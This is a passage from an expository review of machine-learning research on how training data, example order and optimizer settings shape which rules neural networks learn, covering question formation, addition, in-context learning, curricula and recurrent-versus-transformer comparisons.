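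The important difference between statements is the position of the extra clause. In a *centre-embedded* sentence, the clause interrupts the main one, as in "The walrus that can sing does move". In a *right-branching* sentence, it comes at the end, as in "The walrus does like the newts that can sing". Qin and colleagues compared training sets with only centre-embedded statements, only right-branching statements, and no statements for copying.

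Every network scored 100% on new sentences of the types seen in training. On sentences where the rules give different answers, the networks' choice of rule for forming questions depended on the statements in the training data, which they only had to copy. When the training data had no centre-embedded statements, none of the 50 seeds produced the hierarchical rule. When all the statements were centre-embedded, the networks strongly favoured it.

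They explain this by what a network needs to know to predict the next word. In a right-branching sentence, the auxiliary directly follows its subject, so knowing which words tend to follow each other is enough. In "The walrus that the newts do like does move", the second auxiliary, "does", has to match "walrus" and not the nearer "newts". To predict it reliably, a network has to keep track of which noun belongs to the main clause, and it can use the same information to find the main auxiliary.

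This may also explain part of what Ahuja and colleagues found about training objectives. If the loss covers only the output, the network can copy a statement without using grammar, because the input already contains the right auxiliary. It has to predict that auxiliary only if the loss also covers the input. But this can't be the full explanation, because a 12-layer transformer trained with a loss on the output alone learned the hierarchical rule perfectly in three of five runs.

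Mixtures of the two sentence types produced less predictable results. Qin and colleagues measured each network's accuracy on the separating sentences every 2,000 steps and averaged the size of the changes. In some runs the accuracy settled down, and these runs always ended near 100% or near 0%. In others it kept swinging until training stopped. When 10% of the mixture was right-branching, the stable runs split into a group that followed the hierarchical rule and a group that followed the linear one. The mean accuracy of such a set of runs describes hardly any of them. (*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) uses the same task to study differences between seeds.)

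The pruning experiments of Ahuja and colleagues suggest that a network can contain both rules before it settles on one. The researchers took a transformer partway through training, when it scored 30% on the separating sentences, and searched for sets of attention heads to switch off. Removing one set left a network that scored 100%, and removing another left one that scored 0%, with no change to the remaining weights. Pruning could still recover the linear rule late in training, after the full network's behaviour had moved towards the hierarchical rule.

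Qin and colleagues also varied diversity, which they measured as the number of different syntax trees among the statements. Two sentences share a tree if swapping words is enough to turn one into the other. With centre-embedded statements only, the results fell into three ranges:

| Different syntax trees | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | Stable training, but the hierarchical rule works only on sentence structures from the training set |
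| 5 to 20 | Accuracy swings during training |
| 50 or more | Stable training that ends in the hierarchical rule |

Qin and colleagues found the same pattern when 99% of the statements were right-branching and they varied the trees in the remaining 1%, except that high diversity now led to the linear rule. Diversity thus affected whether the network learned a general rule, and the share of centre-embedded sentences affected which rule it learned. The thresholds probably don't carry over to other settings, since they come from an artificial grammar with a vocabulary of 72 words.

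### From toy grammars to real text

Results from real text are less clear. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on 10 to 50 million words of the kind of language children encounter, mostly transcribed speech. They removed the sentences that directly support the hierarchical rule for questions from one version of each corpus, and put such sentences back at their natural rate, about 0.2%, in the other. They then tested whether each network predicted a correct question better than an incorrect one, a test on which guessing scores 50%.

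The direct evidence made almost no difference. With 50 million words, the transformers scored 53.8% without it and 54.1% with it, and at 10 and 30 million words they did slightly better without it. By contrast, when Ahuja and colleagues added 10,000 separating examples to their 100,000 ambiguous ones, their transformer soon generalized perfectly. But separating examples made up about 9% of their training set, more than forty times the share in the child-like corpus, and the artificial grammar contained little else to learn.

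Other transformers have scored much higher, so the low scores do not show that transformers are bad at questions. A network with the GPT-2 architecture scored 51.9% after training on 100 million words. The original GPT-2, trained on 40 gigabytes of text, scored 78.7%, and the much newer GPT-5.4 scored above 90% on every sentence type in the benchmark. The two GPT-2 networks have the same architecture, so it does not explain the gap between their scores, but their training differed in more than the amount of text.

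Evidence for a rule can also come from another task or even another language, as the copied statements suggested. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-sized networks on a first corpus, then on English text without the sentences that show that a verb agrees with its subject and not with the nearest noun. They compared first corpora of the same size with and without such sentences. When the first corpus was English, including them raised accuracy on English agreement from 56.0% to 61.5%. The gain was 1.7 points with German, 1.0 with Russian and 0.5 with Japanese.

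The gain depended on shared vocabulary. A language model receives each word or word fragment as a number. When Yamaguchi and colleagues gave the second English corpus entirely new numbers, so that "the" had a different number in each corpus, the gain from English fell to 0.8 points, although the grammar was identical. Keeping 1,000 of the original numbers restored the gain. The researchers froze the network's main layers during the second stage, so ordinary training on several languages at once may give different results.

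McCoy and colleagues found a similar dependence on surface form. They trained a GRU on ambiguous examples of the tense task together with unambiguous questions, and its tense score rose only from 4% to 17%. When they rewrote the tense sentences with auxiliaries to resemble the question sentences, the score reached 99%. They suspect that the network learned agreement from its question data rather than transferring an abstract preference for hierarchy. That data contained statements such as "my zebras by the yak do read", which directly demonstrate the agreement that the tense test requires.

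### Adding longer numbers

In arithmetic, how examples are written can matter as much as their content. A network trained on sums of short numbers may have learned addition, or only a procedure that works for numbers of the lengths in its training set.

The general rule for addition is awkward to apply when a network writes its answer in ordinary notation, from left to right. The sum 4998 + 5001 is 9999, while 4999 + 5001 is 10000, so the first digit of the answer can depend on the last digits of the inputs. If the network writes the answer in reverse, lowest digit first, each new digit depends only on two input digits and a carry of 0 or 1. Children learn this method at school, and each step is the same however long the numbers are.

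The network also has to find which digits are in the same place in each number. *Index hints* help by labelling matching digits with the same letter. For example, 49 + 50 might become a4b9 + a5b0, so the network can match letters instead of counting places. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) still describes ordinary transformers as struggling with longer binary additions without these hints.

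Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) found in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* that success on longer sums depended closely on the data format and the type of position encoding. With the right combination, standard transformers could add numbers 2.5 times as long as those in training, but a different set of starting weights or a different order of the data could ruin this result. More examples of the same kind may not help much. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) describes a case in which networks trained on 30-digit numbers could handle 60 digits, but extra data beyond a certain amount made little difference.

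A helpful format doesn't guarantee that the network learns the school method of addition in the school order, from the lowest digit to the highest. In *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), transformers trained to add four numbers below 1,000 learned the highest digits of the answer first and the lowest last. Reversing the digits of the inputs did not change this order, whether the answer was written forwards or backwards.

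Other tasks can supply the missing information about length. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on reversed addition with numbers of up to 16 digits. Networks trained only on this task did poorly on longer numbers. They then mixed in two related tasks with numbers of up to 32 digits: adding each pair of digits without carrying, and marking where the carries occur. Networks trained on this mixture could often add 32-digit numbers, although every addition example had at most 16 digits. Reversed subtraction had a similar effect.

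Cai and colleagues tested whether longer inputs of any kind would produce the benefit. They replaced the related tasks with one that used the same layout as addition but only required copying the first number, and the benefit disappeared. The benefit was also greatest when the maximum lengths of the two tasks were within a factor of two of each other. It appeared with some random seeds but not others on the same dataset, so the related examples made the network more likely to learn the general procedure but did not guarantee it.

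### Learning from examples in the prompt

*In-context learning* means working out a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to the weights. The variety of a network's training tasks strongly affects whether it learns this rule.

A simple example uses urns of coloured balls. Each prompt lists draws from one urn, and the network has to predict the next colour. Suppose all the training data come from two urns, with 20% and 60% red balls. A network can memorize these proportions and use the prompt only to identify the urn. Or it can estimate the proportion of red from the draws alone, for example by adding one to the count of each colour. After 60 reds in 100 draws, the memorizing network predicts red with a probability of about 0.60, and the counting network predicts it with a probability of 61/102, also about 0.60, so the training data barely distinguish the two rules. But if a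 new urn yields 90 reds in 100 draws, the memorizing network still predicts red with a probability of about 0.60, while the counting network's prediction rises to 91/102, or about 0.89.

Raventós and colleagues found in 2023 that transformers trained on few tasks could only memorize them, while those trained on more than a certain number acquired a general ability to learn from the prompt (recounted in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, 2026). *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found the same shift from memorizing to generalizing in several settings, including urn problems and linear regression, where the network infers a linear formula from example inputs and outputs. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that the shift still occurs when the training tasks are structured rather than spread evenly in all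 directions.

*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* also offers a reason for the threshold. To memorize D urns with K colours each, a learner has to estimate roughly D × K proportions. After N prompts of T draws each, the extra loss from estimating them imperfectly is approximately

DK / (2NT).

With 100 urns and 10 colours, there are 1,000 proportions to learn, and the extra loss after 10,000 draws is 1,000/(2 × 10,000), or 0.05. With 1,000 urns, reaching the same extra loss takes ten times as many draws. The counting rule needs no information about particular urns, so a network can learn it first when there are many urns.

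In the same theory, the network eventually has trained on enough data to memorize even a large collection of urns, and the specialized solution then replaces the general one. The general solution lasts longer when there are more urns. A test on new urns could therefore find in-context learning halfway through training but not at the end.

Training on more varied tasks can also extend in-context learning to tasks outside the training distribution. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that enough task diversity lets the model succeed on tasks with zero probability under the training distribution. Its experiments showed similar effects in transformers such as GPT-2. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025), each task is a direction in space, and the training directions come from a cap on a sphere.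 Networks generalized to directions far outside the cap once the cap's angle reached about 120°. Making the networks deeper hardly changed this threshold.

### When does a failure count against the architecture?

The control experiment replaces the ambiguous training set with one that only the intended rule fits, while keeping the architecture and the rest of the training regime fixed. If the network now learns the rule, it failed earlier because the examples fit more than one rule and its inductive bias favored an unintended one. If it fails again, the cause may be the architecture, the objective, the optimizer or the size of the network.

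McCoy and colleagues ran this control in both directions. They trained 100 word-by-word GRUs and 100 tree-based ones on questions that unambiguously followed the hierarchical rule, and the same number of each on questions that followed the linear rule. Both designs chose the right first word 100% of the time under either rule. Each design could therefore learn either rule, even the linear one, which no English speaker uses, so the original experiment had measured a preference under ambiguous data. The examples that Ahuja and colleagues added serve as the same control for transformers. They also removed the competing linear rule, which a search over 128 pruning settings no longer found inside the network.

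Architecture can also affect which rule a network prefers. To measure that effect, an experimenter has to keep the ambiguous data and change the network. DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, did this by replacing one of a transformer's attention layers with a stack that can track several possible parses at once. The modified network had about as many weights as a plain transformer. It assigned an average probability of 32% to the entire correct question, whereas earlier networks had typically got the whole question right 0% of the time. The plain transformer tended to begin with the correct auxiliary, but its complete outputs matched the linear rule more often. On the tense task, even the network with the stack favoured the linear rule, so the stack did not create a general preference for hierarchy.

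Comparisons between architectures need matched data. In the length experiments of *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026), every architecture receives the same training examples in the same order for a given task and seed, and the same test examples. Differences in the results therefore can't come from one architecture getting a more favorable sample.

A network must also have learned the familiar cases before we can infer from its errors on new ones which rule it tends to learn. DuSell and Cotterell's recurrent networks failed even on new sentences of the same types as those they were trained on. DuSell and Cotterell suggest that a fixed-size memory made it hard to copy whole sentences, which would be a limit of the architecture. McCoy and colleagues' recurrent networks could often do the task when attention gave them access to the whole input.

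When a network fails on inputs longer than those it trained on, researchers can check whether the training data caused the failure by training on longer inputs, as Ruoss and colleagues did with the Missing Duplicate task. But no finite training set contains every length, and a network trained on 500-symbol inputs may still fail at 1,000. Success after training on longer inputs shows only that the architecture can handle the task up to the longest length tested.

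## Does the order of the examples change what is learned or only how fast?

Most training procedures shuffle their examples. A *curriculum* presents them in a deliberate order, usually from easy to hard. This might help a network learn the same function in fewer steps, or it might lead the network to learn a different function. The difference matters when a network trained on shuffled data fails, because a longer run should succeed if order affects only speed, but extra steps may never help if order also affects which function the network learns.

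Bengio and colleagues (2009) proposed in *Curriculum Learning* that the order of examples affects both what a network learns and how fast it learns. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error, so it can get stuck in a *local minimum*, where no small change helps even though better weights exist elsewhere. The early examples could affect which minimum it reaches. The paper compares a curriculum to a continuation method, which solves a smoothed version of a problem and then tracks the solution while gradually restoring the original problem.

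### Starting small

*Learning and development in neural networks* (Elman, 1993) described a case in which the order of the examples seemed to determine whether training succeeded. Elman trained a recurrent network to predict the next word in sentences from a small artificial language, such as "boys who chase dogs see girls". Verbs had to agree with their subjects even when a relative clause came between them. When training began with the full language, the network failed to master even its training sentences.

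Elman then divided the training into five phases of 10,000 sentences. The first phase had only simple sentences, and the share with relative clauses rose by 25 percentage points in each phase, reaching 100% in the last. This time the network learned the language and handled new sentences well. Both outcomes recurred with different starting weights, network layouts and learning rates. In a second version, Elman used the full language throughout but restricted the network's memory, wiping its feedback after every third or fourth word at first and at longer intervals later. This also worked, and Elman suggested that young children's limited memory might help them learn language in a similar way.

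Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, could not reproduce the benefit. They trained a similar network on six versions of such a language. Half of their 240 runs began with simple sentences, and the other half used a corpus with 75% complex sentences throughout. Starting simple was not better for any of the six languages, and overall it was worse. When they searched for more favourable conditions, they found a benefit only when relative clauses were unrelated to the main clause, even in number, and every sentence in the final corpus contained a relative clause.

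Rohde and Plaut also repeated the experiment with settings close to Elman's. Starting with complex sentences still gave the lower error, 0.088 against 0.107, but both errors were high. With their own learning rate, starting weights, output units and loss, the error was 0.0042. Changing the order altered the error by about a fifth, while changing the other settings cut it by a factor of about twenty. Elman's network probably failed because of how it was optimized, although this does not explain why it learned when the sentences were staged. Their longer study, *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence* (1999), reported that restricting the network's memory was also unnecessary, and that restricting either the input or the memory hindered learning as the languages became more like English.

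Rohde and Plaut argue that a recurrent network learns short-range regularities first anyway and builds longer ones on top of them. Simplified sentences can even do harm, because the network develops ways of representing them that it later has to rebuild. They allowed, however, that simple inputs may be necessary when a network has to retain information across a long stretch of input that contains no cues to it.

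### Easy images first

In the largest test of ordering, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur trained more than 25,000 image classifiers (*When Do Curricula Work?*, 2020). They scored each image's difficulty by how reliably networks that had not trained on it could classify it. Each strategy started with part of the training set and added the rest on a schedule, with the easiest images first, the hardest first or in random order. The random order is a useful control because the training set still grows but isn't sorted by difficulty.

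On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs, Wu and colleagues tried 180 schedules with each of the three orders, and ran each of the 540 combinations three times. Many combinations beat the average shuffled run, but with 540 combinations, some will do well by luck. Wu and colleagues therefore also trained 540 shuffled networks, put them in groups of three and used the best group as the baseline. No combination did significantly better than that baseline, and the three orders did about equally well. Starting with hard images made the networks learn those images sooner but did not change their final accuracy.

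Easy-first training beat shuffling when training was very short and when some labels were wrong. It did better with 1,760 steps, about five passes through the data, and the gain was larger with 352 steps. At 17,600 steps the advantage was gone, as one would expect if the curriculum affected only speed. Easy-first training also beat shuffling by a large margin when Wu and colleagues scrambled between 20% and 80% of the labels. But the best schedules with 20% and 60% of labels scrambled never reached the mislabelled images, so the benefit came from leaving out bad data.

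Wu and colleagues also found that similar architectures learn images in a similar order even when the images are presented in random order, which fits Rohde and Plaut's explanation. If networks already tend to learn easy examples first, arranging the examples from easy to hard adds little.

In theoretical models, order changes what is learned under some conditions but not others. *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (2021) studies labels that depend on only a few input features, and counts examples as easy when the irrelevant features vary little. In one of its two settings, ordering the examples made no difference under standard training and helped only with added priors, which favour some weights over others. In the model of *Tilting the Odds at the Lottery* (2024), a curriculum reached the best solution from a wider range of starting weights than random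 order did. In another regime, though, starting with cleaner inputs led the network to settle in the nearest bad solution, which a little noise might have helped it escape.

### A task with no easy first step

An image classifier can improve from its first few examples, whatever their order. This early improvement doesn't happen with parity over hidden bits, a version of the earlier parity task in which the learner doesn't know which bits matter. The input has d bits, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them.

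Suppose the bits are independent and each has mean m. With m = 0 the inputs are uniform, and with m = 0.9 each bit is +1 with probability 95%. The simplest way to detect a relevant bit is by its *covariance* with the label, which is the mean of their product minus the product of their means.

For a relevant bit, multiplying the label by the bit makes that bit appear twice. Its square is 1, which leaves the product of the other k − 1 hidden bits, with mean m^(k−1). The label has mean m^k and the bit has mean m, so the covariance is

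m^(k−1) − m^(k+1) = m^(k−1)(1 − m²).

For an irrelevant bit, the product contains k + 1 different bits and has mean m^(k+1). Subtracting m^k · m leaves exactly 0. For k = 10, the values are:

| Mean of each bit (m) | Covariance with a relevant bit | Covariance with an irrelevant bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.0015 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.074 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.018 | 0 |

The covariance is greatest when m² = (k − 1)/(k + 1), which gives m ≈ 0.90 for k = 10. At that bias, an estimate of an irrelevant bit's covariance from 1,000 examples would typically be off by about 0.013, so the relevant bits are easy to distinguish from the irrelevant ones.

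With uniform inputs, no single bit gives any clue to the parity of k bits when k is above 1. Cornacchia and Mossel (2023), in *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities*, point out that the parities of two different sets of bits have zero covariance under uniform inputs, even if the sets differ in only one bit. If the target is the parity of 10 bits out of 100, there are about 17 trillion possible sets, and a learner with nine of the ten bits right gets no sign that it is close.

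A bit's covariance with the label matters to gradient descent because it can appear directly in the gradient. In a proof in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi, 2023), the first-layer weights start at zero and the output weights start equal. With the paper's loss, the first step changes the weight on each bit in proportion to that bit's covariance with the label. During a first phase of training on biased inputs, the weights on the relevant bits grow to nearly the same value and the others stay near zero. Each hidden unit then receives roughly the sum of the relevant bits, which determines how many of them are −1. A second phase trains the output weights, which combine units with different thresholds so that the output flips each time the number of −1s goes up by one.

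Training only on biased inputs is not enough, because they hardly ever have many −1s among the hidden bits. With m = 0.9 and k = 10, about 60% of the examples have none, and fewer than one in 10,000 have five or more, compared with 62% of uniform inputs. Cornacchia and Mossel found that networks trained only on strongly biased inputs reached zero training loss but still made many errors on uniform ones.

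Their two-phase curriculum solved this problem in an experiment with 20 hidden bits out of 100. A two-layer network trained first on inputs with a mean of 0.95, then on uniform inputs. Its error on uniform inputs stayed at 50% during the first phase but fell quickly to zero after the switch, and the network had learned the parity within 16,000 epochs. Without a curriculum, the same network was still at chance after 25,000 epochs. Testing the network on uniform inputs at the end of the first phase would have shown no sign of learning, although it had probably already identified the relevant bits.

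Cornacchia and Mossel also proved that a two-phase curriculum lets a two-layer network learn such parities with computation that grows as a fixed power of d, and the power is the same for every even k. Under uniform inputs, the known lower bound for gradient methods of limited precision has an exponent that grows with k. But they acknowledge that their curriculum draws labelled examples from a distribution that the network trained on shuffled examples never receives. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of order with the effect of better data.

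### The same examples in a different order

Abbe and colleagues removed this confound by drawing the examples for both kinds of training from the same mixture. A small fraction ρ of the inputs are *sparse*, with few −1s, and the rest are drawn uniformly at random. Curriculum training starts with only the sparse inputs, identified by counting −1s, and then uses the full mixture. Shuffled training uses the full mixture throughout, so the few sparse inputs in each batch have little influence on the gradient.

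The proof concerns noisy gradient descent, which limits the size of each gradient and adds random noise to it. Ignoring logarithmic factors, Abbe and colleagues established two results:

- **With the curriculum,** a two-layer ReLU network trained one layer at a time learns any parity of k bits in about d steps, for fixed k. The network has a number of weights roughly proportional to d.
- **Without it,** no fully connected network with about that many weights can do so in about d steps, whatever its depth, if k is at least 6 and sparse inputs are rare enough. When ρ is below d⁻⁴, it needs at least about d² steps.

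The second result comes from a limit on the accuracy of shuffled training after T steps:

accuracy ≤ 1/2 + T · (PA/τ) · √(1/N + Cρ²m^(4k) + 1/B).

Here P is the number of weights, A/τ is the ratio of the largest allowed gradient to the noise, N is the number of possible sets of k bits, B is the batch size, m is the mean of the bits in sparse inputs and C depends only on k. The combined factor multiplying T is small, but the limit rises in proportion to T, so after enough steps it passes 100% and no longer rules anything out. The theorem therefore shows that shuffled training is slower. To conclude that shuffled training cannot learn the task, one has to fix the number of steps in advance, somewhere between what the two methods need.

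The conditions of the theorem are also far from practice. It requires batches of at least about 1/ρ² examples, or around 10¹⁶ per step when d = 100 and ρ = d⁻⁴. The negative result does not cover ordinary stochastic gradient descent without added noise, because no one has a technique for proving such limits for it. Abbe and colleagues don't expect the noiseless version to do better.

Their experiments used more ordinary conditions. They trained all four hidden layers of a network together, in batches of 64, to identify 5 relevant bits among 100. When every batch contained new examples, training with the curriculum took about the same number of steps for every ρ, while shuffled training took longer as sparse inputs became rarer. At ρ = 0.5, learning was slower with the curriculum than with shuffling, presumably because shuffled batches already contained plenty of sparse inputs.

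The experiments with fixed datasets bear more directly on what a network learns. Abbe and colleagues trained networks with and without a curriculum on the same examples until training converged, then measured accuracy on new inputs. For some dataset sizes, only the network with the curriculum generalized, most clearly at ρ = 0.01. The order of the examples therefore changed the function the network learned, not just how long it took. Further training might not have closed the gap, because the gradient is small once a network fits its data. However, the late shift to the hierarchical rule in question formation shows that longer training can close such a gap. More data did close it, since with a million examples the network could learn the parity from uniform inputs alone. Order can therefore determine whether a network generalizes when examples are limited, just as it can when training steps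 are limited.

### Functions that defeat a short curriculum

Biased inputs help with parity because the same rule applies to biased and uniform inputs. Cornacchia and Mossel constructed functions without this property and called them *Hamming mixtures*. The label is the parity of one set of hidden bits if the number of +1s in the input is at or below a threshold, and the parity of a completely different set if it is above.

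Suppose there are 1,000 bits, the threshold is 375, and the first phase uses inputs in which each bit is +1 with probability 1/4. Almost all of these inputs have between 200 and 300 +1s, so the network learns only about the first parity. The uniform inputs of the second phase have around 500 +1s, and their labels come from the second parity. The network has learned nothing about which bits the second parity uses, and uniform inputs provide no first-order signal for finding them.

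Cornacchia and Mossel proved that for every curriculum that has a bounded number of phases and ends in uniform inputs, there is a Hamming mixture that cannot be learned with it. The result holds for noisy gradient descent on fully connected networks when the size of the network, its precision and the number of steps grow only polynomially with d, and the number of bits in the second parity grows with d. The function depends on the curriculum, so the theorem does not identify a single function that is unlearnable under every curriculum. They conjecture that a gradual shift from biased to uniform inputs would work for all Hamming mixtures.

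### Remembering across a distance

Some of the clearest effects of a training schedule have since come from the exception that Rohde and Plaut allowed, tasks that require remembering something across an uninformative stretch. Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, tested small recurrent networks on such a task. Each sequence began with four key-value pairs, followed by a run of distractors and then one of the keys. The network had to give the matching value, and guessing scored 1.9%.

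The best of these designs recalled values from 32 pairs with 98% accuracy when there were no distractors, so four pairs were well within its memory. Yet with distractors, all 45 runs of three recurrent designs stayed at chance, even on the shortest sequences, of 64 symbols. Networks with attention scored 100%. These results alone don't show that recurrent networks cannot do the task.

Boesch and Wee then changed only the training data. For each batch, they picked a random gap between the pairs and the final key, from zero to the maximum, while still testing at the maximum. In one comparison, accuracy rose from 2.1% to 100%. Across ten seeds, seven networks passed 80%. When they instead kept the maximum gap and trained the network on four answers per sequence, one of ten passed 80%. With both changes, six of ten did.

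They call this a distance curriculum, but the gaps come in random order throughout training. The improvement is better evidence that the network needed some training examples with short gaps than that the order mattered. Their later experiments do test the schedule, using a harder task in which the distractors reuse the four keys with wrong values. The table gives the number of runs that passed 80%.

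| Sequence length | Gaps in random order | Gap grows on a fixed schedule | Gap grows only while accuracy stays high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4 of 20 | 18 of 20 | not tested |
| 256 | 0 of 9 | 4 of 5 | not tested |
| 512 | not tested | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The first row combines networks that read only forwards with networks that read in both directions. At length 256, some of the random-order runs still failed after four times the usual number of steps, which suggests that they were not merely slow. At length 512, both schedules used the same architecture and number of steps. The fixed schedule moved on to longer gaps whether or not the network had mastered the shorter ones, while the other moved on only when a running estimate of accuracy was above 60%.

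These results are strong for such small samples, but they come from one family of artificial tasks, and the nine failures at length 256 were pooled from several configurations. A growing gap also changes how much training the network gets at each distance, so the experiments don't completely isolate the effect of order. They still show that a network can fail in every run under one schedule and succeed in every run under another with the same number of steps.

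### Ordering text for language models

Wu and colleagues suspected that curricula would matter more for large language models than for standard image classifiers, because language models make few passes over their data and the data are less clean. They designed their short and noisy image experiments to imitate these conditions. They also cited two early language models, GPT-3 and T5, as evidence that curricula are standard practice for text. But in both cases they pointed to non-uniform mixing, which gives some sources more weight than others. Mixing changes how often a network trains on each kind of text, but it need not put the examples in any particular order.

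*Beyond Shallow Heuristics* (Toborek, Müller and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence, concluding that human intuition about which language is difficult can guide the ordering of pretraining data. This supports the idea that some orderings help, but the benefit may disappear with longer training, as it did for images.

Boesch and Wee also tried their accuracy-based schedule on much larger models, transformers that they had converted into recurrent language models. With 1.7 billion weights, all three runs learned the recall task, with accuracies of 94% to 99%, compared with one partial success in three before the change. With 8 billion weights, two of three runs succeeded. But every successful model fell to chance on tokens outside its training range. The schedule had helped the models learn to recall particular symbols across a distance, but not a general procedure for recalling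 any symbol.

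## Can the optimizer and learning rate change which architecture looks better?

The optimizer and its settings can matter as much as the schedule of examples, which took some recurrent networks from chance to near-perfect recall when it was changed. The most important setting is usually the *learning rate*, which scales the size of each training step. If it is too low, the weights barely move in the time available, and if it is too high, the steps overshoot and the loss may grow without limit. The best value differs between architectures, so a comparison that uses one value for all of them may favour the architecture that value suits.

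### Storage and ease of training

By 2016, researchers widely believed that gated networks such as the LSTM and the GRU were better than the simple recurrent network, but they didn't know whether gated networks could do more or were only easier to train. To find out, Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo (2016) compared six recurrent architectures in *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks*. For each architecture and task, they used an automatic tuner over hundreds to thousands of complete training runs. The tuner used the results of earlier runs to choose the learning rate and other settings for later ones.

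To measure how much a network can store in its weights, they gave it random inputs with random yes-or-no labels. There is no rule to discover, so the network can only memorize. If it gets a fraction p of b labels right, the information it has stored, in bits, is

b · [1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)].

With 1,000 labels, a network that gets them all right has stored 1,000 bits, one that gets 90% right has stored about 531, and one that gets half right has stored none. The tuner also adjusted the number of labels, because too few leave capacity unused and too many lower the accuracy. Dividing the most bits stored by the number of weights gives the capacity per weight.

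All six architectures stored between 3 and 6 bits per weight, averaging about 5. The simple network did slightly better than the gated ones. In a separate test, each architecture had to reproduce a list of random numbers some steps later. It could do this only if it had at least as many hidden units as there were numbers, so each unit held about one number. The architectures also reached nearly the same loss when predicting the next character of Wikipedia text, provided they had the same number of weights. Delétang and colleagues later matched the number of units instead, which made the gated networks look better because it gave them more weights.

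Architectures differed greatly on hard-to-learn tasks. On counting parentheses and adding numbers, good settings took longest to find for the simple network, and only gated networks succeeded in deep stacks. Collins and colleagues also tried 1,000 random settings on the parentheses task. With eight layers, training diverged in 18.7% of runs for the simple network and 4.0% for the LSTM. They concluded that earlier rankings of recurrent architectures had mostly reflected ease of training.

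That conclusion applies only to how much a network can store. The architectures can still differ in which functions they can compute. For example, there is a proof that an LSTM can count in ways a GRU cannot. The figure of 5 bits comes from trained networks, so better training might raise it.

### A narrow window for recall

Boesch and Wee's key-value task is a form of *associative recall*, which means looking up something from earlier in the input. In the version with several queries, the input lists pairs such as K 3 B 8 T 5 M 2 and then repeats some of the keys. The right answer is 5 after T and 3 after K. Memorizing fixed pairs doesn't help, because the pairs change from one sequence to the next, and the same symbol can be a key in one and a value in another.

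A recurrent network must store all the pairs in its fixed-size state. In 2023, Arora and colleagues reported that modern recurrent models solved the task only if their width (how many numbers represent each symbol) roughly equaled the sequence length. Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*, suspected that poor tuning had exaggerated this limit. They focused on *state-space models*, of which Mamba is the best known. These are recurrent networks whose memory update is linear, which makes them efficient to train.

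Okpekpe and Orvieto searched for the best learning rate for every combination of architecture, width and sequence length, using three seeds and a finer grid than Arora and colleagues used. For recall, the sequences had 64 to 512 symbols and 4 to 64 pairs, and the networks had six widths from 64 to 2,048. The study took more than 3,000 runs.

Two-layer transformers solved the task over a wide range of learning rates. Mamba and a related design called Hyena scored near zero at most rates and close to 100% at a few, which the earlier, coarser grid of learning rates could miss. With the finer grid, Mamba solved the task on sequences much longer than its width. On a second task, copying a string, Mamba also worked only in a narrow range of learning rates.

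Okpekpe and Orvieto hypothesize that Mamba is sensitive to the learning rate because it multiplies its stored memory by a decay factor at each step. A factor of 0.9 leaves only about 0.003% of a signal after 100 steps, and the gradient that could adjust how the network stores a distant symbol shrinks in the same way. The hypothesis fits their finding that DeltaNet, a recurrent design that corrects the value stored under a key and has no such decay, was about as tolerant of different learning rates as a transformer.

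With only one layer, the ranking reversed:

| One-layer network | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|
| Transformer | 2% |
| Transformer with a convolution | 99% |
| Mamba | 99% |
| Mamba without its convolution | 98% |
| Mamba without its gate | 98% |

The plain transformer failed at every width, even with a tuned learning rate, probably because it has only one attention layer and lookup takes two steps: finding the earlier T, then reading the symbol after it. Two attention layers can do one step each. A *convolution* blends each position with its neighbours, so the position of the 5 can also record that T came just before it, and a single attention layer can then find the 5 directly. The transformer's failure therefore looks like a limit of its one-layer design, whereas Mamba's failures at most learning rates were clearly not caused by a limit of its design.

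### The part of the gap that tuning leaves

Okpekpe and Orvieto's results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that transformers and state-space models differ mainly in how they train, not in what they can express. Even after tuning, Hyena remained well behind transformers at small widths. With one layer and sequences of 256 symbols, it needed a width of 1,024, while Mamba needed 64. In a comparison of position encodings, Mamba scored 99% with every encoding, but Hyena and two other recurrent designs, H3 and RWKV, scored between 19% and 33%.

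On the copying task, Mamba needed more width:

| Network | Layers | Width | Weights (millions) | Copying accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 12 | 1,024 | 150 | 100% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,024 | 80 | 0% |
| Mamba | 24 | 1,024 | 150 | 16% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,408 | 150 | 100% |

A comparison that matched the number of weights by adding layers would have suggested that Mamba can't copy. But Mamba's need for width is also a real constraint, because a fixed-size state can hold only a limited amount of information. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) derives how the state and the embedding (the list of numbers that represents each symbol) must grow with the vocabulary, and changing the learning rate can't remove a requirement like this.

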